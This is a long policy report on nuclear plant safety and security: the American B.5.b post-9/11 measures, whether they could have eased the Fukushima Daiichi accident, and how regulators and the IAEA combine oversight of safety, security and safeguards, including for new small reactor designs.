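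### Cooling a reactor with a fire pump

Suppose an aircraft has burned out a plant's control room and electrical panels. The reactor has shut down, but its fuel will boil water away for days. The crew can bring up a portable pump with its own engine and connect a hose to the reactor's pipes. That is not enough, because a boiling water reactor (the type at Fukushima) runs at about 70 times atmospheric pressure and a fire pump reaches perhaps ten. So the crew has to work in order:

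1. Connect batteries to a water-level gauge to find out whether water still covers the fuel.
2. Connect batteries to a relief valve and open it, so that steam escapes into the containment and the pressure in the reactor falls.
3. Pump water in at once, because the open valve is also draining the reactor.
4. Vent the containment, turning the valves by hand if necessary, before the steam damages it.

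The used fuel sits in an open pool, so crews can cool it with a hose or a spray. All of this equipment is ordinary. The hard part is finding the right terminals and valves in the dark, and crews can only learn to do that before an emergency.

The order gave few such details. It required plants to use "readily available resources", and the NRC and the industry disagreed about what those were. Lyman (2011), in *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11*, traces the dispute using a chronology that the NRC had kept from the public. Plants were supposed to comply by 31 August 2002, but the NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, took nearly five years to agree on what compliance meant. It took another two years for the plants to comply and the NRC to inspect them. The industry also avoided having to write the measures into each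 plant's emergency, security and guard-training plans. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, but the dates come from the NRC's chronology.

The NRC kept the order secret because an attacker could use a plant's plan for surviving a fire to choose what to destroy next, such as the shed that holds the pump. The order was still closed to the public in 2016, according to *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016), a study by the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body. However, the NRC published a draft of the general duty in April 2008 and added the duty to its regulations on 27 March 2009 (the date given in the NRC's *Strategies and Guidance to Address Loss of Large Areas of the Plant*). The public could then read that American reactors had to be able to survive the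 loss of large areas to explosions and fire, but not how a particular plant would do it.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 to 15 March 2011

The fullest public inquiry was by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, which published its findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). At 14:46 on 11 March an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Units 1, 2 and 3, which were running, shut down automatically. A reserve line from another company failed to supply Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. The emergency diesel generators started and powered the plant for about fifty minutes.

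The tsunami then flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of about 5.5 m and destroyed the generators, seawater pumps and wiring. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, which left their operators without lights, gauges or remote control of the valves. Unit 3 kept its batteries until early on 13 March. TEPCO had prepared for blackouts by arranging for neighbouring reactors to share generators, but the tsunami had disabled those reactors as well. Outside power did not return for nine to eleven days.

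Each of the three reactors could still be cooled for a while. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a tank in which steam from the reactor turns back into water and flows back down without a pump. It works only when its valves are open, and the operators had closed them before the wave came. TEPCO maintains that this was to slow the cooling, while several workers involved told the commission that they were checking for a leak. After the blackout nobody promptly confirmed whether the condenser was working, and TEPCO had given its staff no manual or training for this.

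Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from their reactors. The pumps at Unit 3 ran one after another for a day and a half in total, and the one at Unit 2 ran for nearly three days.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in cooling lost | About the time of the tsunami, 15:37 on 11 March | 02:42 on 13 March | Noticed at 13:25 on 14 March |
| Fuel begins to emerge from the water | 18:10 on 11 March | 09:10 on 13 March | 17:00 on 14 March |
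| Core damage begins | 18:50 on 11 March | 10:40 on 13 March | 19:20 on 14 March |
| Crews begin pumping in water | 05:46 on 12 March | 09:25 on 13 March | 19:54 on 14 March |
| Time from tsunami to core damage | 3 hours | 43 hours | 76 hours |

The times for the fuel come from a computer simulation by TEPCO, so they are less certain than the others.

Overheated fuel reacts with steam to make hydrogen. The gas blew apart the Unit 1 building on the afternoon of 12 March and the Unit 3 building on the morning of 14 March. Early on 15 March the Unit 4 building exploded too. Its reactor had been shut down for inspection, but hydrogen had flowed in from Unit 3 through the ventilation system. At about the same time the containment of Unit 2 failed and released a large amount of radioactive material. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

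### What the regulator passed on

Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission of Japan's National Diet found that NISA had not passed the B.5.b measures on to TEPCO, and cited this as an example of the regulators' negative attitude to new knowledge from abroad. It concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the measures and TEPCO had acted on them.

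TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), a review of the company's own failures, describes a missed chance in 2009, when the NRC asked it to assess the impact of an aircraft collision. The manager in charge of reactor safety asked NISA about this but got no information. It is unclear whether the officials refused to answer or did not know. NISA had sent TEPCO instructions on terrorism after 2001, but the company tightened its security without preparing for the damage an attack might do.

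NISA may have felt bound to protect what the Americans told it in confidence. But it could have justified ordering every plant to buy pumps and batteries by earthquake risk alone, without mentioning aircraft or revealing where the idea came from.

TEPCO puts only part of the blame on NISA. Its presentation *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), subtitled "It Passed by Our Unobservant Eyes Many Times", lists public documents that should have alerted the company. They include the NRC's draft rule of April 2008, a 2006 study for Congress that recommended sprays for cooling used fuel in a damaged pool, and a December 2006 report by an American research institute on coping with conditions beyond a plant's design. European utilities had considered portable equipment for severe accidents as early as April 2001, five months before the attacks. TEPCO also had an office in Washington, and its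 staff visited American plants without noticing the new measures.

### Would it have worked?

The crews at Fukushima had to act without these measures, and their response is the best evidence that the measures would have helped. They pumped water from fire engines and used makeshift batteries to power gauges and relief valves. TEPCO calls these actions very similar to those B.5.b required. The crews worked by torchlight from a manual with missing pages, and they had to improvise much of the procedure as radiation levels rose.

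At Units 2 and 3, preparation might have saved enough time to prevent damage. After Unit 3 lost its last pump, water from outside took almost seven hours to reach it. At Unit 2 the delay was six and a half hours, and in the simulation the water arrived only 34 minutes after damage began. A trained crew with a pump already connected could easily have been faster. It would have had almost two days to prepare at Unit 3 and almost three at Unit 2.

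At Unit 1, however, a crew would have had two and a half hours before the fuel began to emerge from the cooling water. They would have been working during aftershocks and tsunami warnings, on ground where the tsunami had carried off manhole covers. Opening the condenser's valves by hand might have gained time, but some of them were inside the containment, where nobody could go. The parliamentary commission also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in Unit 1, which would have left even less time. *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Nuclear Security* (Takeda, 2013) notes that the other three main Japanese inquiries rejected the idea that the earthquake had damaged the reactors.

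The loss of Unit 1 also made it harder to save the other reactors. The explosion at Unit 1 interrupted work at Units 2 and 3, and the explosion at Unit 3 interrupted work at Unit 2 again. The measures might therefore have failed at Unit 1, and crews would then have had to make them work at Units 2 and 3 amid the wreckage.

Whether the equipment would have survived the tsunami depends on where TEPCO would have kept it. The American order concerned fires and explosions, and a store that was safe from a burning reactor building could still have been in the tsunami's path. The tsunami swept away vehicles, heavy machinery and oil tanks. Some fire engines survived and the crews used them, so equipment stored on higher ground would probably have survived too. But TEPCO did not believe a large tsunami would come, so it would have had no reason to put its pumps there.

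Someone planning for an aircraft crash naturally thinks of one damaged area, but at Fukushima three cores needed water. A single pump might have served Unit 1 first, since the cores did not all need water at once, but by 14 March all three needed a steady supply and the used fuel needed watching. Even a pump in the right place did not guarantee success. In the simulation, the core of Unit 3 began to suffer damage 75 minutes after injection had started.

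The commission's report says that the accident may have been preventable, but also that nobody could have changed the course of events once all power had gone. These judgements are compatible because the second takes TEPCO's poor training and preparation as given. TEPCO, more cautiously, thinks the B.5.b measures might have slowed the accident and eased it "somewhat". The timings support a conclusion between the commission's and TEPCO's. The measures would probably not have saved Unit 1, but with enough equipment on high ground they had a fair chance of saving Units 2 and 3. That would have made a great difference, given the release from Unit 2 and the hydrogen that flowed from Unit 3 into Unit 4.

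### The American equipment in 2011

This assumes that Japan would have carried out the measures well, which the American record gives some reason to doubt. After the accident, the NRC inspected the B.5.b arrangements at American plants and, Lyman reports, found multiple gaps and weaknesses. These might have ranged from a missing hose fitting to a pump that would not start. Lyman's main criticism is that the measures had never become part of the plants' emergency plans. A crew might therefore not know when to use them, or might find that they conflicted with other instructions.

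Japan would also have had little time to copy the American programme before March 2011. If the American companies and their regulator settled the requirements only around the end of 2006 and finished the first round of inspections two years later, a Japanese version might have been barely complete when the accident happened.

American regulation had other weak points. In 2000 Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, calculated that hydrogen explosions during a long blackout would very likely break open certain small containments. Plants with these containments have igniters to burn the hydrogen off early, but the igniters need electricity. In 2003 the NRC found that backup power for the igniters was worth its cost, but it then dropped the planned regulation because the owners promised to install the backup voluntarily. Lyman blames industry pressure, though the documents do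 not prove it.

### FLEX: the same idea for natural disasters

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for extreme natural events in much the way they had prepared for fires and explosions. The industry met the order with a programme called FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies. Companies bought portable pumps, generators, batteries and hoses, and machines to clear debris. They keep some on site and more in regional depots. They also had to write procedures, train staff and maintain the equipment.

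FLEX dealt with the two main weaknesses of B.5.b by requiring plants to protect the equipment from floods, earthquakes and storms, and to have enough of it for every reactor on a site at the same time. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond Design Basis Events* (2019) turned the order, and another on instruments for fuel pools, into a permanent regulation. A draft would also have required what the NRC called an "integrated response capability", which was close to what Lyman had found missing in 2011, but the final version does not list it among its main provisions.

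It is hard to say whether FLEX would work in a disaster. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) judged it too early to assess, and no American plant has since faced anything like the 2011 tsunami. The advantage of FLEX is that it does not depend on guessing the cause of a disaster, since a plant that has lost power may need a pump whether a wave or a bomb was responsible.

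Two years later, a National Academies committee examined what the accident meant for plant security. It inferred that the plant's fences, cameras and alarms must have been badly affected. The team that controlled access left the site for part of 15 March. The committee knew of no serious security incident, but Takeda reports that unidentified people were working at the plant early in the accident. American rules require backup power for perimeter alarms but don't specify how long it must last. The committee recommended that FLEX, a safety measure that began as a security precaution, also include security equipment such as portable lights and intrusion detectors. It also recommended protecting the stored FLEX equipment against sabotage.

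### Secrecy or a weak regulator?

One of two explanations for Japan's failure to adopt the measures is that security officials kept useful knowledge from the people responsible for safety. The NRC did keep its order secret, and a TEPCO manager who asked NISA about aircraft learned nothing. Secrecy also affected the wider debate. The NRC's security review delayed the public version of the 2006 study on used fuel, which came out with passages removed.

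The other explanation is that NISA and the companies would have ignored the measures anyway. One way to test this is to look at how they treated warnings that nobody had kept secret:

| Warning | What happened | Response in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Blayais, France, 1999 | A flood got past the sea wall and cut off power | TEPCO studied the cause and ignored the possibility of losing all power |
| Maanshan, Taiwan, 2001 | Outside power failed and the emergency generators did not start | TEPCO reported that this was very unlikely at its plants, and the regulators accepted the report |
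| Madras, India, 2004 | A tsunami flooded the seawater pumps | TEPCO took no immediate action |

Since 1991 Japan had left preparations for severe accidents to the companies that ran its nuclear plants. The regulator, NISA, told them that they need not consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. When the regulators began to favour binding rules in 2010, the companies lobbied to slow them down because they feared the cost and feared that admitting a danger would help residents who were suing to close plants.

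According to the Japanese government's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, TEPCO had also estimated a yearly chance of roughly one in 10,000 that a tsunami would be higher than the plant was designed to withstand, and concluded that the risk was not high. But a single wave of that size could disable every layer of protection at several reactors at once, so core damage would be about as frequent as such waves.

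A weak regulator is therefore the better explanation. It explains why Japan neglected both B.5.b and the floods and blackouts abroad. Secrecy explains only the neglect of B.5.b, and only partly, because the American rule had been public for two years when the tsunami came. Takeda, comparing the Japanese inquiries, also attributes the delay to faults in the regulatory system. NISA was under a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The agency spent its time on minor incidents and moved its staff around so often that they relied on the companies' expertise.

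Secrecy still did some harm. It kept outsiders in Japan from asking why their plants lacked equipment that American plants had. It also denied the TEPCO manager a chance to make a case inside the company, though the manager would probably have failed because TEPCO's leaders considered further safety measures too expensive.

NISA was responsible for reactor safety and also gave TEPCO its instructions on terrorism, so it could have connected the two subjects without consulting another agency. When Japan replaced NISA in September 2012, the new regulator's independence from the industry and the ministry mattered more than combining safety and security in one agency.

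## 2012 to 2026: merging regulators and guidance

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, began work in September 2012 with responsibility for safety and security, and it took over safeguards the following April. In a joint report in 2023, the IAEA's safety and security advisers observed that more and more countries have a single regulator for all three fields, and named Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States as examples. Finland also has one, as do most countries without nuclear power, where there is less to regulate.

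South Korea has a single commission, but it relies on one expert institute for safety and another for security and safeguards. France has a separate authority for each field.

Having a single regulator does not guarantee that safety and security specialists work together. The NRC was responsible for both safety and security in the 1980s, yet its reviewers encouraged door systems that could keep operators out of the control room. Japan's NISA was also responsible for both, and it left plants unprepared for the loss of all power. Much therefore depends on how a regulator divides the work internally.

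### One regulator, several kinds of specialist

In Canada, one law covers all three fields, and one body, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, enforces it. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024), a collection of advice and case studies for regulators, describes how the commission judges each plant in 14 areas. These include security, safeguards, radiation protection, waste and the fitness of equipment. The commission receives a public report on all 14 areas every year.

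Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued security principles in 2017 that closely follow its older safety principles. It kept each security concept the same as its safety equivalent wherever it could, so many operators could extend their existing safety procedures to cover security. The office also has a Security Informed Nuclear Safety team, which checks operators' studies of vital areas. These studies call for knowledge of both safety and security, and the team's members understand radiation protection and natural hazards as well as the effects of explosives.

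Hungary's Atomic Energy Authority oversees safety, security and safeguards under decrees that the government issued at the end of 2015. It has found that one inspector can cover all three at a low-risk site, but that a power plant is too complex for this. Inspectors get basic training in every field but expert training in only one, and at nuclear facilities each of them inspects either safety or security. Safety and security inspectors visit together mainly to examine computer systems and emergency response.

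Sweden has gone furthest in rewriting the rules. In 2008 it merged its nuclear safety and radiation protection agencies, and the new agency adopted a single term, *strålsäkerhet*, which now covers radiation protection, safety and security. But specialists continued to handle the fields separately for a long time, each with their own methods. The agency then decided to write its requirements around functions. A designer starts with a function such as cooling the core, lists the events that could stop it, including both accidents and the attacks in the design basis threat, and shows that the plant can withstand them.

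### France links the fields in pairs

French practice assumes that safety, security and safeguards rest on different principles and should keep them. Under what Vial calls "3S = 2 x 2S", France has linked safety with security and security with safeguards, but not safety with safeguards.

The first link begins when a company applies to build a plant. In its preliminary safety report, the company must describe possible accidents, including the consequences of malicious acts it has studied under the Defence Code. The safety authority cannot judge that part alone, so it draws on the data and expertise of the energy ministry's security department. Under a 2021 decree, most of which was due to take effect in 2023, the safety authority must also tell the ministry if a safety inspector notices something that matters for security while the plant is operating. The article that Vial quotes creates no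 matching duty for security inspectors, who may also notice things that matter for safety.

The second link is a central account of all civil nuclear material in the country. The security department needs it to know where the material is and whether any is missing. The safeguards authority uses the same figures for France's declarations to the IAEA. In 2021 a public institute, IRSN, kept this account and gave technical support to both authorities. France merged most of IRSN with the safety authority in January 2025, but the reform did not put security or safeguards under that authority.

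Norway, which has no power reactors, has decided to coordinate safety, security and safeguards but has not yet settled how. The Norwegian government's *The interface between safety, security and safeguards*, a short chapter of its national strategy, requires people to coordinate the design of measures for all three purposes. It promises a review of the regulations and "administrative arrangements" to manage the overlap, but does not name the body that would settle a disagreement.

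### Who decides when requirements collide

Suppose fire specialists want to add an emergency exit to the building that holds a plant's backup generators, because workers could otherwise be trapped. Security specialists object that an attacker could blow the door open and reach the generators.

In Hungary the reactor department of the Atomic Energy Authority would handle the application, but every affected section would have to consent. The security section could block the change until someone proposed a door it could accept, perhaps a heavier one that opens only from inside and sets off an alarm. If the sections still disagreed, the Atomic Act puts safety before any other consideration. The operator could not appeal to a higher administrative body.

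The Hungarian rule is clear, but it may settle fewer disputes than it seems to, because the security section could argue that keeping saboteurs away from the generators also protects the public from radiation and is therefore a matter of safety. The IAEA's account of the Hungarian system gives no example of a dispute decided under the rule.

In France, the safety authority and the energy ministry would each apply their own code. Vial writes that any national coordination they need takes place under the prime minister, so a serious deadlock would presumably end up there. The two authorities have a good reason to settle minor disputes themselves, such as one over a fire door, because few prime ministers want to deal with them.

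Canada gives neither safety nor security priority over the other. Its commission authorises only facilities that are both safe and secure. This rules out a door that is unsafe or insecure but, like the American regulation of 2009, is less useful for choosing between two doors that meet both requirements.

In Britain, safety and security requirements have conflicted over cyberattack exercises. Regulators expect operators to rehearse their response to an attack, and the most realistic rehearsal would have authorised hackers target the systems that control a working plant. But that could disturb the plant and put the operator in breach of its licence conditions. Tabletop exercises and simulated attacks have been much easier to arrange. Safety and security inspectors have been working with cyber specialists on a method for deciding which live tests are possible. Having one office responsible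 for both sets of requirements helps, because an operator dealing with two separate regulators would have to negotiate with each in turn.

None of these procedures is fast enough for an emergency. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021) records a 2018 meeting of more than 120 officials and operators from 64 countries. They thought the highest decisions in an emergency must rest with one authority or one named person who can weigh both safety and security. They also found this hard to rehearse, because full-scale exercises need many staff from both fields and senior managers often cannot attend.

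### Inside the IAEA

The IAEA has brought safety and security together in one department but has kept safeguards separate. Findlay (2024), in *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime*, recounts that the agency's security office was originally part of the safeguards department. That made sense as long as the main fear was the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. In 2002 the agency moved the office to the safety department, which already dealt with the security of radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. The move united work on all radioactive material, but it cut the security staff off from the inspectors who account for plutonium. In 2013 the office became a division, and the safety department added "security" to its name.

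The IAEA's legal powers also separate safeguards from safety and security. Under a safeguards agreement, its inspectors have a right to enter a plant and ask questions. In safety and security, the agency can only offer advice and send reviewers when a government invites them. Findlay thinks it has never been realistic to hold security inspections alongside safeguards inspections, because most member states would oppose them.

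The agency has a committee that coordinates its safety and security publications, and the chairs of the committees that draft them also meet. Security and safeguards have no such formal link. Findlay found two practical overlaps, in training on national systems for accounting for nuclear material and in advice on small reactors. Governments set up the accounting systems for safeguards but can also use them to detect theft.

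Safety and security share a department, but the agency still writes its advice on them in two separate series:

| | Safety standards | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting committees | Five, for nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies | One |
| Body above the committees | Commission on Safety Standards | None |
| Who approves the second tier of documents | Board of Governors, made up of member states | The head of the safety and security department |

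The Board approves the single document at the top of the security series. Even so, the IAEA's advisers noted that people put more effort into the safety standards than into the security guidance, though the two are equally valuable.

In April 2009 the agency's security advisers and the Commission on Safety Standards set up a joint task force to consider bringing the safety and security series closer together. It concluded that safety and security matter equally and that the review process should reflect this. Since then, drafters in one field have been able to consult those in the other and look for conflicts before publication. The task force also outlined a long-term vision of one merged series, with new committees under a "Commission on Safety and Security Standards".

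By 2023 that had not happened. The advisers give no single reason, but they describe one obstacle in the top documents of the two series. The leading safety document sets out general principles for anyone who runs a nuclear facility, while its security counterpart lists, in more prescriptive terms, what a state's security system must contain. Most of the safety principles would suit security as well, but the agency would still need the list for states in some form, so a merger would not produce one simple document. The agency would also have to decide how much of a security draft an open safety committee could review. Governments would have to agree too, and some had told the 2018 meeting that they intended to keep their national arrangements unchanged.

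### Four reports, 2019 to 2024

European regulators produced the first of this period's main guidance documents. In 2017 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) formed a task force of safety and security experts. Its report, *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), lists 13 places where safety and security meet at operating power plants and ties 12 of them to WENRA's existing safety requirements. The association of European nuclear security regulators endorsed the report.

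WENRA found that existing regulations already covered most of the 13, so it mainly added a checklist. It gives a mechanical backup for an electrically controlled door as an example of sound design, a lesson American operators had learned from the 1986 accident at Surry. It also advises staff not to assume the cause of any emergency until someone has confirmed it. Otherwise, guards may keep out the fire crew because they assume an attack, or operators who assume a fault may send an unarmed technician towards a saboteur.

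Countries disagreed widely at the international meeting, according to the IAEA's 2021 account. The participants did not try to agree on a model. They suggested three definitions of "interface", and found that safety and security experts understood words such as "scenario" and "assessment" differently. Some languages have only one word for safety and security, which makes the agency's guidance hard to translate into law.

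The participants also saw a problem for plant operators when regulators use different styles. A safety regulator may set a goal and let the operator choose how to reach it, while a security regulator prescribes specific measures, such as the height of a fence. An operator answering to both may end up with two sets of procedures for much the same purpose. According to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019), the report was to be the first in an IAEA technical series to cover both fields.

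According to the same news report, the agency's two advisory groups were to produce a joint report within two years, but it did not appear until April 2023. INSAG-24 had dealt only with power plants, while the new report covered every use of radioactive material, including transport and medicine. Its main proposal concerned culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine how people behave when nobody is checking. The idea of a safety culture came from the safety group's review of the Chernobyl accident. Security specialists later adopted the idea, and under the 2005 amendment to the Physical Protection Convention, organisations should give priority to security culture.

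The IAEA's advisers thought the separation had been useful while governments were still learning to take security seriously. They now wanted one integrated culture with clear responsibilities. They also asked for a common glossary, a strategy for a single set of international standards, more joint methods for assessing risk, and training in which each profession teaches the other. They accepted that a country might have separate authorities, as long as those authorities cooperated effectively.

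Lydie Evrard, head of the agency's safety and security department, responded more cautiously. In the IAEA's *New Publication*, which announced the report, she called for "compatible" measures so that neither field compromises the other, a standard that two separate cultures could meet.

The 2024 report, which contains the national case studies, covers the daily work of regulators, and much of it concerns changes to a plant. New wiring may need a duct through a wall that is also a security barrier, and construction machinery left on site may be useful to an attacker. Such weaknesses may last only a few days, but an attacker can wait for them. The IAEA therefore suggests a formal process for every change, with something as simple as a line on a checklist to remind engineers to consult security staff.

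### Which requests the agency has met

The officials who met in 2018 wanted the agency to consider publishing practical guidance on safety and security together, and it has partly done so. The 2021 and 2024 reports cover both fields, but each carries a notice that its advice does not represent a consensus of member states, so a country can ignore them more easily than a safety standard.

The request for a common glossary overlapped with work already under way. The advisers' treaty figures date from September 2021, and the agency issued an interim edition of a combined safety and security glossary in 2022. Shared definitions will not remove every misunderstanding. In 2024 the agency still cited "defence in depth" as a term that both fields use but that leads to quite different measures in each. Specialists who miss the difference may misunderstand each other or, worse, wrongly believe that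 they agree.

The agency has not met the larger request for one set of standards, at least as of the 2024 report, which still quotes from two series. Progress towards one culture for safety and security is harder to judge. Canada's regulator uses "safety culture" to mean both safety and security culture. Pakistan's regulator already had a programme for assessing safety culture, but was still working out how to assess security culture and planned to consider combining the two afterwards.

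### Arguments against merging

One objection to merging is that specialists may lose their skill. If drafters write one rule for both fields, they may leave out whatever applies to only one of them. The IAEA warns that harmonised rules can become too general and dilute the expertise each field needs. In its experience, regulators tend to alternate between harmonising and specialising. Hungary's decision to keep separate inspectors for power plants suggests that the risk to expertise is real. This risk is a stronger argument against merging jobs than against merging organisations, since specialists can work in the same organisation without doing each other's work.

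Another danger is that safety staff, who are used to working in the open, will reveal a plant's security weaknesses by mistake. The risk grows with the number of staff who know about them. A regulator can limit it by deciding who needs to know, and Canada generally includes its licensing and inspection staff in that group. But a safety reviewer who may not see the security plan cannot tell whether a new barrier blocks an escape route.

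Safety may also crowd out security, which is usually the younger and smaller field. A merged commission at the IAEA could easily end up with five committees for safety and one for security. The agency's rule for management systems requires organisations to combine safety, security and other aims "so that safety is not compromised", though a later paragraph protects both. Some countries at the 2018 meeting had at first treated security culture as part of safety culture. Britain's regulator has had to encourage its security inspectors to become as qualified as its safety inspectors typically are. This also supports merging, because security staff in a separate agency might never have been compared with safety inspectors.

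A single culture raises a harder problem, because safety and security staff react differently to mistakes. Suppose a technician admits to having left a valve closed on an emergency cooling line. A safety manager wants to thank the technician, fix the procedure and tell other plants. A security manager has to ask whether it was really a mistake, since a malicious insider would do the same thing and offer the same excuse. This difference seems more serious than the IAEA suggests. The agency considers it superficial because both fields must find a balance between complacency and understanding, but a technician who expects questions from a security officer may decide to say nothing, and the plant would then lose a warning that both managers needed. A rule defining when a reported error becomes a security matter would help employees know what to expect.

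Findlay's objection concerns security and safeguards, and is more about diplomacy than daily work. Safeguards put governments under suspicion, so meetings about nonproliferation often turn into arguments between them. Almost every government, however, opposes nuclear theft and terrorism. A draft summary from a 2023 preparatory meeting for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recorded disputes over the Middle East, the slow pace of disarmament and Australia's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, but none over the core issues of nuclear security.

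Governments have tried to keep nuclear security apart from disputes over disarmament and safeguards. The organisers of the nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016 largely kept disarmament off the agenda. The IAEA's member states adopt a separate resolution on security each year, which Findlay thinks protects security work from disputes over safeguards. If they combined the security and safeguards resolutions, a government that objected to an inspection could hold up help for another country's border guards. Findlay still favours closer contact between technical experts, and his argument does not apply to merging safety with security, because neither involves accusing a government of wanting a weapon.

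### How little is known about results

There is very little evidence on whether merged regulators or joint guidance have made plants safer or more secure. The most likely source is the IAEA's peer reviews, in which foreign experts examine a country's arrangements at its request. The IAEA has collected the "good practices" that reviewers found where safety and security meet. Reviewers praised one regulator for keeping safety, security and safeguards in the same organisation, and a radiation safety authority for voluntarily setting up an informal working group with the other organisations involved in physical protection. They evidently thought that either approach can work. But they judged only the arrangements, and the collection does not report whether conflicts became rarer or whether anyone found them sooner.

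WENRA's task force searched international reporting systems and national experience for accidents and incidents in which safety and security had affected each other. It traced one recommendation, on controlling changes to a plant, to German operating experience. It did not describe the cases it found or say how many there were. Governments also keep many security incidents secret, so outsiders cannot compare the records of merged and divided regulators.

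The limited evidence suggests that merging regulators is not enough by itself. Participants in the 2018 meeting reported that staff can work in isolation within a single regulator as well as in separate ones, and Sweden's specialists kept their separate methods after its regulators merged in 2008. The best argument for a single regulator is practical. It can require every section to approve a change, as Hungary does, and put an explosives expert on the same team as a radiation protection expert, as Britain does. Separate authorities can do these things too, but they need a formal agreement and permission to share secrets. Regulators of either kind could test their arrangements by counting how often a joint review changed a design or procedure, and they could publish the total without revealing any weakness.

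## 2015 to 2026: designing new reactors for all three purposes

A joint review of safety, security and safeguards can change far more while a reactor is being designed than after it is built. Designers of existing plants usually worked out safety first and left security and safeguards until near the end, partly because nobody has to count nuclear fuel until it arrives on site. Giving an inspector a clear view of the fuel pool might then require moving a wall. Many of the small reactors that have recently attracted interest exist only on paper, so their designers can still plan for accidents, attackers and inspectors together. The industry calls this "3S by design", and calls its two newer parts "security by design" and "safeguards by design".

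### Small plants and few people

A small modular reactor (SMR) usually produces up to 300 megawatts of electricity, and its sections are built in a factory and assembled on site. In 2014 national regulators formed the SMR Regulators' Forum to discuss the problems such reactors would raise. *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023) lists 28 "common positions" that one of the forum's working groups agreed on about planning for all three purposes. The contributors included officials from France, which still has a separate authority for each purpose.

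On a large site, safety equipment, guard posts and fuel stores can be in different buildings with different staff. Williams, Cipiti and Evans point out in *A Systems-Theoretic Framing for an Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, and Security* (2021) that a small reactor puts all of these in one confined space. A plant with only a few dozen employees is also too small to have separate safety, security and safeguards teams.

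Guards are the most expensive problem, because a country's design basis threat is the same for a small reactor as for a large one. Suppose defending against it requires ten armed guards on duty at all times, and each post takes five employees to cover nights, holidays and sickness. The plant needs 50 guards whether it produces 1,000 megawatts or 50 megawatts, so the smaller plant pays 20 times as much for guards per unit of electricity.

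Many developers hope to avoid this cost through better safety. Their reactors contain less fuel, and many cool it passively, for example with water that circulates without pumps. Some developers claim that core damage would be 100 times less frequent than at a large reactor. They argue that a plant would need fewer guards if even a successful attack could not release much radiation.

The forum wants developers to prove this in a security assessment. A low accident frequency is not enough, because a saboteur can cut a pipe that carries water downhill, even if the pipe would almost never fail by itself. Williams, Cipiti and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces* that a probabilistic safety assessment may omit passive equipment that has no moving parts to fail. Analysts who use that assessment to decide which rooms to lock could then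 overlook the equipment that matters most.

### Fuel that is hard to count

At an ordinary reactor, inspectors count large fuel assemblies. Two of the new designs would make their work harder. In a pebble-bed reactor, the fuel consists of small balls, or pebbles, that pass through the core many at a time. Operators have to measure each pebble as it comes out to decide whether to send it through again. Williams, Cipiti and colleagues use an example in which 2,000 pebbles contain one significant quantity, so a safeguards inspector could count sealed canisters and hardly worry about one missing pebble. A security officer would still worry, because a thief could use a single spent pebble to spread radioactive material. If the designers plan the measuring machine for both safeguards and security, the measurements operators already need could also provide the security record.

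In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is part of a hot liquid. Some of it can plate onto the inside of the reactor, and operators may have to drain the rest into another vessel. Preliminary research found that the measurement error for such a reactor can exceed a significant quantity. Inspectors would therefore face the problem they already have at reprocessing plants, and would have to rely more on seals and cameras.

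### Four features that the three purposes share

The regulators' forum discusses several features that matter for more than one purpose. Four of them show how differently the same equipment can affect safety, security and safeguards.

| Feature | Helps | Can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Security, by keeping intruders out. Safeguards, by showing that nobody has entered a room | Safety, by delaying emergency crews. Safeguards, by keeping inspectors out |
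| Surveillance cameras | Security and safeguards | Either one, if the two sets of cameras interfere with each other |
| Material accounting | All three, because each needs to know where the fuel is | Security, if the records reach a thief |
| Remote data links | Safety and safeguards, by letting people monitor the plant from elsewhere | All three, if an attacker uses the link to get into the plant's computers |

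Sharing equipment could save money, and some researchers have proposed using one set of cameras to watch the fence, the fuel and any developing accident. The forum rules this out for safeguards because the IAEA will not use a plant's security cameras. Inspectors are checking the state, which could tamper with pictures from a system it controls. Designers can still save money by reserving places for both sets of cameras at the start. They also have to consider what the inspectors' equipment might do in an accident. In an earthquake, for example, a cabinet of IAEA instruments could fall onto a component that the reactor needs for safety.

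Data links matter more at a small plant because its owner may want to run it remotely with few people on site. The forum suggests that some links may have to be one-way, so that data can leave the plant but not enter it. Such a link would work for inspectors, who only need to receive pictures and measurements, but an operator could not use it to control the reactor remotely. Some of the proposed sites also lack a reliable internet connection.

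### An underground reactor with a sealed core

A hypothetical reactor sits at the bottom of a single shaft, with enough fuel sealed inside to last 30 years. The forum mentions one sodium-cooled design with a core life of that length.

For safety, the ground protects the reactor from a crashing aircraft, and nobody can drop a fuel assembly while refuelling. But the site could flood, and firefighters would have to go down the same shaft that workers were using to escape.

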